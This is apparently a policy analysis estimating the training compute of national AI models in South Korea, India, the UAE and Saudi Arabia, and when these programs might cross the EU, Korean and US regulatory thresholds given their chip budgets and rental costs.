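At Upstage's slower speed the total would be 5.0 × 10^24. Both totals are below the European threshold of 10^25, but the Commission accepts estimates within 30% of the true figure. Adding 30% to the first total, 8.1 × 10^24, gives 1.05 × 10^25. At SK Telecom's speed the run would reach 10^25 after about 223 days and 10^26 after about six years.

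A team that built on its own earlier model could cross the threshold sooner. If LG expanded K-EXAONE 2.0 again and trained the result for six months at the faster speed, the European count would also include the two earlier models, which together used 2.9 to 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the assumptions above. The total would be between 1.1 and 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP, so LG would cross the threshold even though no single run had done so.

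In practice no team is likely to spend half a year on one run, because the ministry plans its third evaluation early in 2027 and the teams also need chips for experiments and post-training. SK Telecom's main run for A.X K2 used about a quarter of the chip time that 768 chips could supply in half a year. With the same share, 1,000 chips would give about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, roughly what the Korean models have already used. The present competition therefore seems unlikely to take any team past 10^25 FLOP, except perhaps by building on earlier models.

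### The frontier program for 2027

The ministry has concluded that the competition is too small. In May and June 2026 it consulted about ten experts from major AI companies, who reportedly agreed that the country needed far more investment. In July Bae Kyung-hoon, the science minister, proposed spending more than 3.5 trillion won, about $2.6 billion, on a separate "frontier-class" model. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, the government's budget proposal for 2027 allots 4.7 trillion won to the frontier program, about $3.5 billion at the same exchange rate. Of this, 3.85 trillion won, about $2.9 billion, would pay for more GPU capacity.

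The National Assembly has not yet approved the money. It reviews the budget in the autumn, and the ministry expects a final figure at the end of the year. The ministry would then open applications, and development could begin as early as February 2027, when the ministry also expects to name the two winners of the existing competition.

Whether the GPU budget could buy a cluster capable of 10^26 FLOP depends on the price of a chip together with its servers, network and building. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 180 days would need about 12,400 B200s at SK Telecom's speed, or about 20,100 at the speed in Upstage's plan. The budget would cover 12,400 chips at up to 310 million won each (about $230,000), or 20,100 chips at up to 190 million won each (about $140,000). Those limits are five to eight times the value per chip of the current support for the three teams, which totals 120 billion won, or about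 40 million won ($30,000) per chip. That value is not necessarily what it costs to buy and install a chip, but unless the full cost is several times higher, one cluster bought with the whole budget could pass South Korea's own threshold in half a year, and with it the compute test in the AI Basic Act.

The sustained speed is the weaker assumption because it comes from a run on 512 chips. A cluster more than twenty times that size would have to pass far more data between its chips. In SK Telecom's tests for A.X K1, an unsuitable configuration on only 64 servers cut the speed to a quarter of what was planned. If the large cluster ran at only half of Upstage's planned speed, the budget would still be enough at up to about 96 million won per chip.

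Whether the government keeps the chips together matters more, and it has not decided how to distribute them. Kim Sun-min, a member of the Assembly's science committee, complained that the ministry speaks of two separate programs but submitted a plan to the Assembly that combines them. The ministry answered that it had set aside no separate GPU budget for the existing competition this year. The two winners of that competition may therefore draw on the same 3.85 trillion won as the frontier developers.

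If two developers split the money equally, the highest price per chip at which each could reach 10^26 would halve, to about 155 million won at SK Telecom's speed and 96 million at Upstage's. Either could still pass 10^26 if chips cost around 40 million won. With ten recipients, the limits would fall to about 31 million and 19 million won, below the per-chip value of the current support, and none of the ten would be likely to reach 10^26 in six months. Each would still easily pass 10^25, which takes only about 1,240 chips at the faster speed or 2,010 at the slower one, because a tenth of the budget would buy more than 9,000 chips at 40 million won. How the government divides the chips will therefore largely determine whether a Korean developer reaches South Korea's threshold of 10^26, but developers could reach the European threshold of 10^25 under almost any division.

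## India: large chip allocations and small training runs

India's best-known national models took less computation to train than any of South Korea's, although Sarvam AI, the Bengaluru start-up that built them, had more chips. Sarvam trained its largest model with about 7 × 10^23 FLOP, calculated from its published numbers. Half a year of computing on all its chips would have been enough for a single training run above the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Korean teams cut their training data to fit the computing power they had, whereas Sarvam seems to have been limited more by the kind of model it chose to build, by engineering trouble and probably by cost.

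### The IndiaAI Mission

The Indian government launched the IndiaAI Mission in 2024. Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B and 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) gives the mission's budget as 10,372 crore (103.7 billion) rupees, or a little over $1 billion. This budget covers chips, datasets, models, applications and training courses. South Korea's budget proposal for 2027 allocates well over twice as much to GPU capacity alone.

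The mission offers its chips to start-ups, researchers and developers at subsidised rates. According to the Government of India's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), the pool had 38,231 GPUs at the end of August 2025, and the government was building a separate secure cluster of 3,000 newer chips for "sovereign and strategic applications".

The mission gives model builders further help. In its first phase, it chose four start-ups, starting with Sarvam, and offered them credits and funding for up to 25% of their compute costs. This support is 40% grants and 60% equity, so a start-up can receive at most 10% of its compute costs as a grant and another 15% in exchange for giving the state shares.

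If all 38,231 chips were H100s working on one run, each at the 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second that SK Telecom assumed for the similar H200, the run would reach 10^25 FLOP in eight days and 10^26 in 79. Because the pool is shared, nobody will use it that way, and the share that one developer gets matters much more than the total.

### What Sarvam's models took

Sarvam released two models with open weights, meaning that anyone can download the trained parameters. Its earlier Sarvam M was a further-trained version of Mistral Small, a French model, but the company trained the new ones from scratch, in India, on the mission's chips. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* puts the pre-training data at 12 trillion tokens for the larger model and 16 trillion for the smaller one. Both use a mixture-of-experts design. The smaller model has 2.4 billion active parameters, and the model card for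 the larger one, Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8*, gives 10.3 billion. The usual formula gives:

Sarvam 105B: 6 × 10.3 billion × 12 trillion ≈ 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Sarvam 30B: 6 × 2.4 billion × 16 trillion ≈ 2.3 × 10^23 FLOP

The model's published dimensions make the figure of 10.3 billion active parameters plausible. Nvidia, whose engineers helped with the work, describes 32 layers, 31 of which contain 128 experts each and send every token to eight of them, leaving 120 idle. With the dimensions on the model card, and assuming the usual three weight matrices per expert, one expert has about 25 million parameters. The idle experts therefore hold about 94 billion of the model's 106 billion parameters, leaving about 12 billion. That remainder includes the table that turns tokens into numbers, which the computer looks up instead of multiplying, and this could explain the lower figure of 10.3 billion.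 Using all 12 billion would raise the training-compute estimate only to about 9 × 10^23 operations.

Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) also gives about 10 billion and 2.4 billion active parameters for the two models. The larger model scored 18 on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index and the smaller one 12. The best Korean model had scored 32 in January. On this index, the 105B trailed all four open models of about its size in the comparison, which scored between 22 and 33, although Sarvam calls its models globally competitive for their class. All four activate more parameters per token. The 105B did better on some agentic tasks, in which a model uses tools over many steps, and beat two of the four there.

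### Why the runs were so small

Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People* reports that Sarvam's training scaled across more than 4,096 H100 chips at the data-centre operator Yotta. Suppose that Sarvam had 4,096 of them for six months and put them all on one run at the same assumed speed:

4,096 chips × 182 days × 86,400 seconds × 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP

Pre-training the two models took about 4% of the compute the cluster could have supplied in six months. The six months and the speed are both assumptions, but neither has to be exactly right for the gap to be large. At the assumed speed, the cluster would have finished both pre-training runs in about a week and needed 74 days to reach 10^25 FLOP.

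Part of the explanation is that Sarvam also used the chips for other work. Nvidia lists three models pre-trained from scratch, with 3, 30 and 100 billion parameters (the last is the 105B). Even if the smallest was dense and trained on 16 trillion tokens, it adds no more than 2.9 × 10^23 FLOP, so the three final runs still come to about 5% of the half-year total. Sarvam also tested different mixtures of training data, generated synthetic text for every category of its data, and ran reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding, web search and tool use, but it gives no compute figures for any of this. The European count would include the synthetic data and post-training, but together they would need more than twelve times as much computation as pre-training to bring the 105B to 10^25 FLOP.

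Some of the capacity was lost. According to Nvidia, Sarvam's early clusters were unreliable during month-long pre-training runs, chips often sat underused while ordinary processors prepared the data, and standard software for spreading a model over many chips could not keep up. Nvidia has an incentive to exaggerate these early problems in a customer story, and it doesn't mention any run that failed outright. If the 105B model had trained for 30 days on all 4,096 chips, each chip would have averaged only about 7% of its peak speed, compared with the 30–50% typical of large runs. Either Sarvam trained on far fewer chips, about 750 at the assumed speed, or the cluster ran very inefficiently.

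A shortage of text is a weaker explanation for the model Sarvam built, since Sarvam trained its smaller model on 4 trillion more tokens than its larger one. A shortage would matter for a run of 10^25 FLOP, because a model with 10.3 billion active parameters would need about 160 trillion tokens to use that much compute, ten times the larger of the two datasets.

The model's design explains most of the gap between its training compute and the European threshold. A dense model with the same 105 billion parameters, trained on the 16 trillion tokens that Sarvam used for its smaller model, would have taken 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP, almost exactly the threshold. Sarvam wanted models that are cheap to run. Its 30B model powers a conversational service that needs quick replies, and Sarvam adapted it to run on laptops as well as data-centre chips. With those aims, the company has little reason to use a large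 allocation on one very large model.

Cost probably also favoured small runs. At the invented price of $2 per GPU-hour from the first section, and at the assumed speed, pre-training the two models would have cost about $1.4 million, and a run of 10^25 operations about $14.5 million. The mission's subsidised rates would lower both figures, but even with the maximum support the start-up would have to pay three-quarters of the larger one.

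### Other teams and larger models

Joshi names BharatGen alongside Sarvam as one of the national language models in which India has invested heavily, but gives no parameter or token count for it. Sarvam's known figures still give a rough yardstick for BharatGen and the other three start-ups. A model trained on 12 to 16 trillion tokens passes 10^23 FLOP at about 1.0 to 1.4 billion active parameters, and 10^25 FLOP at about 100 to 140 billion. Any serious language model trained on that much text will exceed 10^23 FLOP, but reaching 10^25 would take roughly ten times as many active parameters as Sarvam's model has.

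Sarvam says it will train significantly larger models, including some specialised for coding and agentic work, but its announcement gives no date or size. It also says that the 105B overtook the 30B on benchmarks "remarkably early in training", which gives it a reason to keep scaling up. The 105B has 4.3 times as many active parameters as the 30B. Another 4.3-fold increase, with training on 16 trillion tokens, would take about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is in the range of the largest Korean estimate and below 10^25. A second such increase would take about 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP.

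India may already have the hardware for a training run of 10^25 FLOP, since Sarvam's cluster could complete one in 74 days. The planned secure cluster could do it in about the same time if its 3,000 chips are B200s running at the speed SK Telecom achieved.

### The eight-exaflop machine

India is also due to get a large machine from abroad. In February 2026, during the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the Abu Dhabi technology group G42 and the American chip company Cerebras announced an 8-exaflop (8 × 10^18 FLOP per second) supercomputer for India, funded by Emirati capital. According to *UAE to deploy 8 exaflop supercomputer in India* (2026) from MBZUAI, an Abu Dhabi AI university and partner in the project, the machine will be in India, operate under Indian rules, and be open to universities, start-ups, smaller companies and ministries. Middle East AI News' *UAE to deploy 8 exaflop AI supercomputer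 in India* notes that the partners gave no timeframe. In May, G42 announced commercial terms for 64 Cerebras CS-3 systems, which it will install and run with India's Centre for Development of Advanced Computing, but again gave no start date.

The 8-exaflop figure is probably not comparable to the peak speeds of H100s. At face value, it equals about 8,100 H100s, twice Sarvam's cluster. But Cerebras (2024) rated an earlier machine, also built from 64 CS-3 systems, at "8 exaFLOPs of AI", a kind of unit the company had used before. Cerebras (2022) advertised a machine made of 16 older CS-2 systems as having more than 1 exaflop of "AI compute" but only 120 petaflops (0.12 exaflops) of dense compute at 16-bit precision, the number format of ordinary training arithmetic. The larger figure presumably counts multiplications by zero that the machine can skip. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic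 that training a model requires, so the dense figure is the one to use for an ordinary run.

If the CS-3 has the same ratio between the two figures, the Indian machine would perform about 0.96 exaflops of dense arithmetic, roughly the peak of 1,000 H100s. The difference decides whether the machine matters for the thresholds:

| Assumed peak speed | Utilisation | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
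|---|---|---|---|
| 8 exaflops, as advertised | 50% | 29 days | 10 months |
| 8 exaflops, as advertised | 30% | 48 days | 16 months |
| 0.96 exaflops, at the CS-2's ratio | 50% | 8 months | 6.6 years |
| 0.96 exaflops, at the CS-2's ratio | 30% | 13 months | 11 years |

These times are calculated and assume that one developer has the whole machine. G42 plans to use it for joint research in health, genomics, energy and geospatial analysis, so no developer is likely to have exclusive use of it for eight months. On the more realistic dense figure, the machine adds capacity equal to about a quarter of what Sarvam has already used, and a developer trying to reach 10^25 would do better with the H100s.

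### The thresholds passed, and India's own position

Both Sarvam models exceed the European Commission's 10^23 threshold for general-purpose AI, and both generate text, as its guidelines also require. Even if the estimate for the smaller model is 30% too high, its training compute would still be at least 1.6 × 10^23. The models would be subject to the lighter of the two sets of European duties, but only if Sarvam places them on the EU market. Neither model is close to any other threshold.

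| Model | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | 106 / 10.3 | 7.4 × 10^23, calculated | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.7% |
| Sarvam 30B | 32 / 2.4 | 2.3 × 10^23, calculated | 2.3 | 2.3% | 0.2% |

India has no compute threshold. A committee appointed by the electronics and information technology ministry wrote the country's AI governance guidelines in 2025. They contain no threshold, and their survey of foreign rules describes the European and South Korean laws without mentioning the thresholds in them. This follows from the committee's general approach, which is to have each sector's regulators govern the uses of AI and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself". The committee sees no need for a separate AI law at this stage, relies on voluntary measures that may later become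 binding, and advises regulators to avoid licences and mandatory approvals unless necessary. One of its seven principles is "Innovation over Restraint", and under another it encourages smaller, "lightweight" models. The government's Press Information Bureau presented the guidelines as part of the February 2026 summit.

The committee uses the term "systemic risk" quite differently from the EU. Its systemic risks include disruptions to the supply of AI caused by market concentration, geopolitical instability and changes in regulation. By that definition, a foreign rule that cut Indian developers off from a market or a supplier could be a systemic risk.

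In the guidelines, the committee lists loss of control over AI systems, one of the dangers that compute thresholds are meant to catch, among its main categories of risk. It asks for human oversight, audit trails and automatic cut-offs where people cannot react fast enough. It also wants regulators to understand how computing power and data flow through the development of AI, which is the closest it comes to compute reporting. Its action plan leaves room for new laws in the long term to deal with "emerging risks and capabilities", though any framework for classifying risk is supposed to rest on evidence of harm in India. Training compute does not fit that test well, because regulators use it to identify models before anyone has been harmed.

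## The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia: models built and capacity hosted

Metabrain, which the oil company Saudi Aramco built and announced in March 2024, is the only Gulf model that Epoch AI estimates at 10^25 FLOP or more. Epoch puts it at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and grades the figure "low-precision". If the estimate is right, a Saudi company passed the European threshold more than a year before South Korea launched its national competition. The region's best-documented models come from the United Arab Emirates, and the largest of those took about 6 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

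Both countries are also planning data centres far larger than their own models need, and foreign companies will use much of the capacity. A training run by one of those companies has different legal consequences from one by a national laboratory, even in the same data centre.

### Metabrain

Epoch's estimate uses two numbers, a parameter count and a dataset size. According to AGBI's *Aramco launches world’s first industrial AI model* (2024), Metabrain has 250 billion parameters and Aramco trained it on 7 trillion "data points" from its 90-year history. Middle East AI News' *World's largest industrial LLM revealed!* calls them 7 trillion "data tokens" and says they include public as well as internal data. If the model is dense and trained on each token once, the usual formula gives:

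6 × 250 billion × 7 trillion ≈ 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP

This agrees with Epoch's figure and is only 5% above the threshold. Rounding in the announcement could account for the whole margin, since a model with 245 billion parameters trained on 6.8 trillion tokens would come out just below 10^25 FLOP.

A bigger doubt is that the announced 7 trillion "data points" may include measurements as well as text, in which case nobody outside Aramco can convert the total into tokens. Ahmad Al-Khowaiter, Aramco's head of technology, told a Riyadh conference in 2025 that the company collects information from 10 billion data points across its facilities every day, according to Oil Review Middle East's *How Aramco is driving AI on an industrial scale*. If he meant daily readings, 7 trillion would be 700 days' worth.

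The estimate also depends on the model's design. If Metabrain is a mixture of experts, its training compute falls below 10^25 FLOP if fewer than 238 billion of its 250 billion parameters are active. With 33 billion active, as in SK Telecom's models, training would have taken 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The estimate could also be too low, because a second pass through the same data would double the total.

Aramco later described a smaller model. In the same speech, Al-Khowaiter said that the version of Metabrain serving the business had 70 billion parameters. Training a model of that size on 7 trillion tokens would have taken 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Ismail (2025), in *Aramco develops AI model to redefine the future of energy*, gives seven billion parameters, which may be an error for 70 billion. The 250-billion-parameter version may still have existed, since companies often train a large model and run a smaller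 one. Fortune (2024) still reported 250 billion parameters in June 2024 and wrote that the model could predict factors such as output and drilling speeds.

Cost doesn't settle the question either, because on the assumptions used for Sarvam, a run of 1.05 × 10^25 FLOP would cost about $15 million, which the world's largest oil company can easily afford.

Most of the possible corrections would lower the estimate, so Metabrain probably fell below 10^25 FLOP, though the evidence is thin. Aramco's engineers told Fortune that they would start using a version with a trillion parameters later in 2024, but Middle East AI News reported in early 2025 that it was still in development. Training a dense model of that size on 7 trillion tokens would take 4.2 × 10^25 FLOP. A mixture-of-experts model could take less than a tenth of that.

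### Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research body of the Abu Dhabi government, builds the Falcon models. The largest is an early one, Falcon-180B, a dense model with 180 billion parameters. The Falcon LLM Team's *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (2023) reports that the team trained it on more than 3.5 trillion tokens, which works out to 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP, or 38% of the European threshold. The team used up to 4,096 Nvidia A100 chips rented from Amazon's cloud.

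TII has since chosen smaller models. *Falcon2-11B Technical Report* (Malartic, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024) reports training on more than five trillion tokens, or about 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The later Falcon-H1 series, which combines the usual attention mechanism with a method that needs less computation on long texts, goes up to 34 billion parameters, as does its Arabic branch, according to Hugging Face's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*. A model of that size would need 49 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP. The reasoning model in *Falcon-H1R* (2026) has 7.6 billion parameters.

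TII's newest language model, Falcon-Emirati, has seven billion parameters and responds in the Emirati dialect. Gulf News' *New Abu Dhabi AI models speak Emirati, transcribe six languages* reports that TII launched it on 7 October 2026 alongside a 1.6-billion-parameter speech model. Hakim Hacid, a chief researcher at TII, told the state news agency WAM that Falcon shows how to develop advanced AI without vast computing resources (*UAE research innovations strengthen national AI capabilities*, 2026).

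Small models have not hurt the country's standing. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Middle East Leads Global Sovereign AI Race, UAE Tops Counterpoint Index*, Counterpoint Research ranked the Middle East as the most mature region for sovereign AI in the first half of 2026, with the Emirates in the lead. It credited the Falcon H1 model for the country's position. A government can evidently gain some prestige from a national model trained with far less compute than any threshold.

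### K2

The K2 models come from the Institute of Foundation Models at MBZUAI, the Abu Dhabi AI university. (They have no connection with the Chinese model Kimi K2.) The K2 Team's *K2-V2* (2025) documents a dense model with 70 billion parameters in unusual detail. The team pre-trained it on 12.25 trillion tokens, then continued through four further stages of 1,769 billion, 590 billion, 229 billion and 131 billion tokens, which introduced worked reasoning and longer texts. That makes about 15 trillion tokens:

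6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

K2-V2 therefore took more computation than any of the South Korean national models, even if LG's total includes its earlier model and assumes the highest token counts. It came closer to 10^25 operations than any other well-documented model from the four countries. With 111 billion parameters instead of 70 billion, the same training would have reached that threshold.

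The figure depends on whether recomputation is counted. To save memory, the team had its chips discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and compute them again during the backward pass, which raised the work from about six FLOP per parameter per token to about eight. Counting this extra work for pre-training alone raises the total to about 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP. The parameter formula leaves it out, but a count from chip-hours would include it. Adding 30%, the margin of error that the European Commission accepts, brings the higher total to 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP.

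Generating synthetic data adds much less compute. K2-V2's pre-training text included about 950 billion words of questions and answers that the team generated with a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model. Generating a token needs only a forward pass, so at about 1.3 tokens per word, this took roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

The K2 Team also shows how a university could have used so much computation. It trained on Nvidia H200s, and its settings (1,200 text sequences per step, three for each group of eight chips) imply that it used 3,200 of them. At SK Telecom's assumed speed, these chips would have finished all the training in about 59 days. The team says its task was to get the best model from a fixed number of tokens, and it repeated better documents to fill out its mix. Korean teams, by contrast, had more text than their chips could process.

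In September 2026 the institute released K2 Horizon, six models with between 0.9 billion and 375 billion parameters. The flagship activates 23 billion of its 375 billion parameters, according to WAM's *MBZUAI's Institute of Foundation Models launches K2 Horizon* (2026). If the institute trained it on 12.25 to 15 trillion tokens, the range for its predecessor K2-V2, the flagship took 1.7 to 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP, about a third of K2-V2's total. The six models together have about 71 billion active parameters, so training each on 15 trillion tokens would take about as much computation in total as K2-V2 did. Thresholds apply to each model separately, so dividing the computation among six models moves the institute further from them.

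### Jais, ALLaM and borrowed weights

Two other model families focus on Arabic. Jais comes from G42, and its largest models have 70 billion parameters. Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority began ALLaM, and the state-owned company HUMAIN has since taken it over and offers a 34-billion-parameter version in its chat service. If these models are dense, the largest Jais models would each need 24 trillion training tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP, and the ALLaM version would need 49 trillion. Both figures exceed the 20 trillion tokens that Upstage planned for Solar Open 1, the highest target among the South Korean and Indian models.

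A training run near the Commission's upper threshold would have to use mostly English, code and synthetic text, because there is not enough Arabic text. Arabic data collected for Jais makes up 2.1% of K2-V2's pre-training mix, or about 260 billion tokens if the team measured the shares in tokens. A model with 70 billion parameters trained only on this data would use 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, barely above the lower threshold.

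A program could cross the threshold with less computing of its own by starting from someone else's weights. Meta's Llama is the most common base, used by 14 of the 25 model projects that disclose one in *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Epoch estimates that Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A Gulf laboratory that fine-tuned it would have a model trained with nearly four times the threshold in total, after perhaps a few days of its own computing. Whether the laboratory would take on the duties depends on the separate European test for modified models.

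| Developer and model | Date | Parameters, total / active (billions) | Training tokens (trillions) | Training compute (FLOP) | Origin of the compute figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aramco, Metabrain as announced | 2024 | 250 / not known | 7, if "data points" are tokens | 1.1 × 10^25 | Estimated by Epoch AI |
| Aramco, Metabrain in service | 2025 | 70 / not known | 7, assumed | 2.9 × 10^24 | Calculated, assuming a dense model |
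| TII, Falcon-180B | 2023 | 180 / 180 | over 3.5 | 3.8 × 10^24 | Calculated from reported figures |
| TII, Falcon2-11B | 2024 | 11 / 11 | over 5 | 3.3 × 10^23 | Calculated from reported figures |
| TII, Falcon-H1 | 2025 | 34 / 34 | not known | below 10^25 unless tokens exceed 49 trillion | Calculated limit |
| MBZUAI, K2-V2 | 2025 | 70 / 70 | 15 | 6.3 × 10^24 | Calculated from reported figures |
| MBZUAI, K2 Horizon flagship | 2026 | 375 / 23 | 12.25–15, assumed | 1.7–2.1 × 10^24 | Calculated from active parameters |
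| G42, Jais | 2024 | 70 / 70, assumed | not known | below 10^25 unless tokens exceed 24 trillion | Calculated limit |
| HUMAIN, ALLaM | 2025 | 34 / 34, assumed | not known | below 10^25 unless tokens exceed 49 trillion | Calculated limit |

### The data centres

CNAS finds that the UAE and Japan account for nearly two-thirds of all disclosed investment in sovereign AI, although its totals mix past spending with announced plans. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) announced the project that gets most of the attention in the Gulf, a planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi that would begin with a 1-gigawatt data centre. The first gigawatt became Stargate UAE. According to Converge Digest, G42 is building it, OpenAI and Oracle will operate it, and Nvidia is supplying GB300 systems.

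No part of Stargate UAE was clearly running by mid-November 2026. The first 200 megawatts were originally due in the third quarter of that year, according to Kamel (2025), *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*. In October an executive at a state-owned AI company said that work had never stopped and the phase was almost finished, according to El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial*. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) called the progress unclear in late October. A press release of 17 November, carried in IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), still described the 200 megawatts as due in 2026.

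The war with Iran has changed the rest of the plan. Iranian attacks in March damaged two of Amazon's data centres in the Emirates, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. Sources told Reuters in September that the government would now probably spread the 5 gigawatts over several sites, some of them underground. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* adds that the first phase should go ahead with some extra protection. Spreading out the chips matters for training in particular, because large runs work best when the chips are close together.

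Saudi Arabia's plans are smaller and at an earlier stage. HUMAIN, which the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund set up in May 2025, agreed with Nvidia to build up to 500 megawatts of capacity over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300 chips. In November 2026 UA.News still described the buildout as a plan.

The size of the Abu Dhabi campus is more certain than the share of it that will serve American companies. UAE Preferred, a promotional site, says the cluster is dedicated to supplying computing power to US companies. Larry Ellison, Oracle's chairman, has said that the finished gigawatt could connect every Emirati government agency and commercial institution to the most advanced models. Both statements could be true if Emirati users mostly become customers of American models. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) reports that G42's chief executive presented AI services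 as a possible export in October and tied the idea to the same campus. According to press reports on the chip deal under negotiation in May 2025, G42 would get about a fifth of the imported chips and American companies the rest, but that split was preliminary.

A national language model would need very little of this capacity. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* quotes Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, who suggests treating one megawatt as enough to serve a country with a mid-sized model in its own language. The data center's first phase alone is 200 times that.

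### Why the host is not the developer

If OpenAI trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP in Abu Dhabi and sold access to it in Europe, OpenAI would be the provider under the EU's AI Act, because it developed the model and placed it on the market under its own name. The Act's definition of a provider does not depend on where the chips are. G42 would have supplied the building, and the Emirates would have supplied electricity and permission, but neither would owe the Commission a risk assessment. American state laws also put their duties on whoever trains the model.

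In the reverse case, TII trained Falcon-180B on Amazon's machines, but Amazon did not become the developer of an Emirati model. A threshold law would have applied to TII.

The Act's definition of a provider also covers those who have a model developed for them. If an Emirati ministry paid an American laboratory to train a large model in Texas and then offered it in Europe under the ministry's name, the ministry would be the provider, even if the work involved no Emirati engineers and no chips in the Emirates. Hosting carries different obligations, mainly the conditions that the United States places on exports of advanced chips.

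So the first 200 megawatts would not count under a threshold law unless an Emirati developer used them. This somewhat weakens warnings that the Gulf's data centres will bring its states under rules written for others. Running OpenAI's models for local ministries doesn't count either, because the thresholds cover only the computation used to train a model.

### What the local share could train

The Emirates already have a cluster for their own use, the Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud, which Oracle operates for the emirate's government. CNAS lists it as running with more than 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. At the 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip that SK Telecom achieved on B200s, 4,000 chips would reach 10^25 FLOP in eight weeks.

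The share of Stargate UAE that stays in local hands has to be assumed. Allowing 2 kilowatts per chip, including its part of the servers and cooling, 200 megawatts would power about 100,000 chips. A fifth of them is 20,000:

20,000 chips × 180 days × 86,400 seconds × 5.2 × 10^14 FLOP per second ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP

One half-year run on that share would pass not only the European threshold but also the South Korean and American ones.

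| Cluster | Status, November 2026 | Chips | Time to 10^25 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H200s behind K2-V2 | Used for K2-V2 | 3,200, inferred from training settings | 94 days | 2.6 years |
| Abu Dhabi Sovereign AI Cloud | Operational | 4,000, reported minimum | 56 days | 18 months |
| HUMAIN's first phase | Planned | 18,000, announced | 12 days | 124 days |
| A fifth of Stargate UAE's first 200 MW | Due in 2026 | 20,000, assumed | 11 days | 111 days |

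All the times are calculated and assume that one developer has every chip. The H200 row uses SK Telecom's assumed speed for that chip, and the other rows use its B200 speed. The B200 speed comes from a run on 512 chips, so the two largest clusters would probably be less efficient. Even at half that speed, a fifth of the first phase would reach 10^26 FLOP in about seven months. A local share of only 5% would take about 15 months at full speed.

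Electricity supply would not prevent such a run. Twenty thousand chips drawing 2 kilowatts each for 111 days would use about 0.1 terawatt-hours, and the National puts the country's 2025 consumption at about 173 terawatt-hours.

The weaker assumption is that anyone in the Emirates wants to train a model above the European threshold. The government bought its sovereign cloud to run public services on data that stays in the emirate, and TII's researchers advertise how little computation they need. The oil company ADNOC has a system built on a 70-billion-parameter language model, but UA.News' *From Oil to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that in November it announced a partnership with OpenAI and G42 to use OpenAI's platform. MBZUAI is the most likely candidate because it has already trained a model with 63% of the threshold compute, but the design it chose for its next flagship probably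 took a third as much as that model.

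## When national programs could cross 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP

At autumn 2026 chip rental prices, a training run of 10^25 FLOP costs about $20 million to $45 million, and a run of 10^26 costs about ten times as much. All four countries could afford a 10^25 run, and only India would find a 10^26 run a heavy expense. When each program crosses these thresholds therefore depends less on chip prices than on how much its backers choose to spend on a single model. On current plans, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates could pass 10^25 in 2027 or 2028, and India and Saudi Arabia by about 2030.

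### What a run costs in 2026

SK Telecom assumed a speed of 3.84 × 10^14 FLOP per second per chip for its first model, or about 1.4 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. At that speed, a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 7.2 million GPU-hours on H100 or H200 chips, and a run of 10^26 FLOP takes 72 million. The first section's figure of 5.6 million GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP is lower because it is based on the European Commission's higher utilisation of 50%.

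The price of those hours depends on the seller and the week. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a mid-October H100 price of $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, but a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised rates. On 7 September the trading platform Ornn priced the H100 at $3.28, the H200 at $4.56 and the B200 at $6.75, according to 정's *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026). The cloud company Nebius charges more for chips on demand, and Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* lists its rates from 1 October.

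| Chip and rate per GPU-hour | GPU-hours for 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^25 FLOP | Cost of 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100, $2.74 (transactions, mid-October) | 7.2 million | $20 million | $198 million |
| H100, $3.28 (Ornn, 7 September) | 7.2 million | $24 million | $237 million |
| H100, $4.50 (Nebius list price, October) | 7.2 million | $33 million | $326 million |
| H200, $4.56 (Ornn, 7 September) | 7.2 million | $33 million | $330 million |
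| B200, $6.75 (Ornn, 7 September) | 5.3 million | $36 million | $361 million |
| B200, $8.50 (Nebius list price, October) | 5.3 million | $45 million | $454 million |

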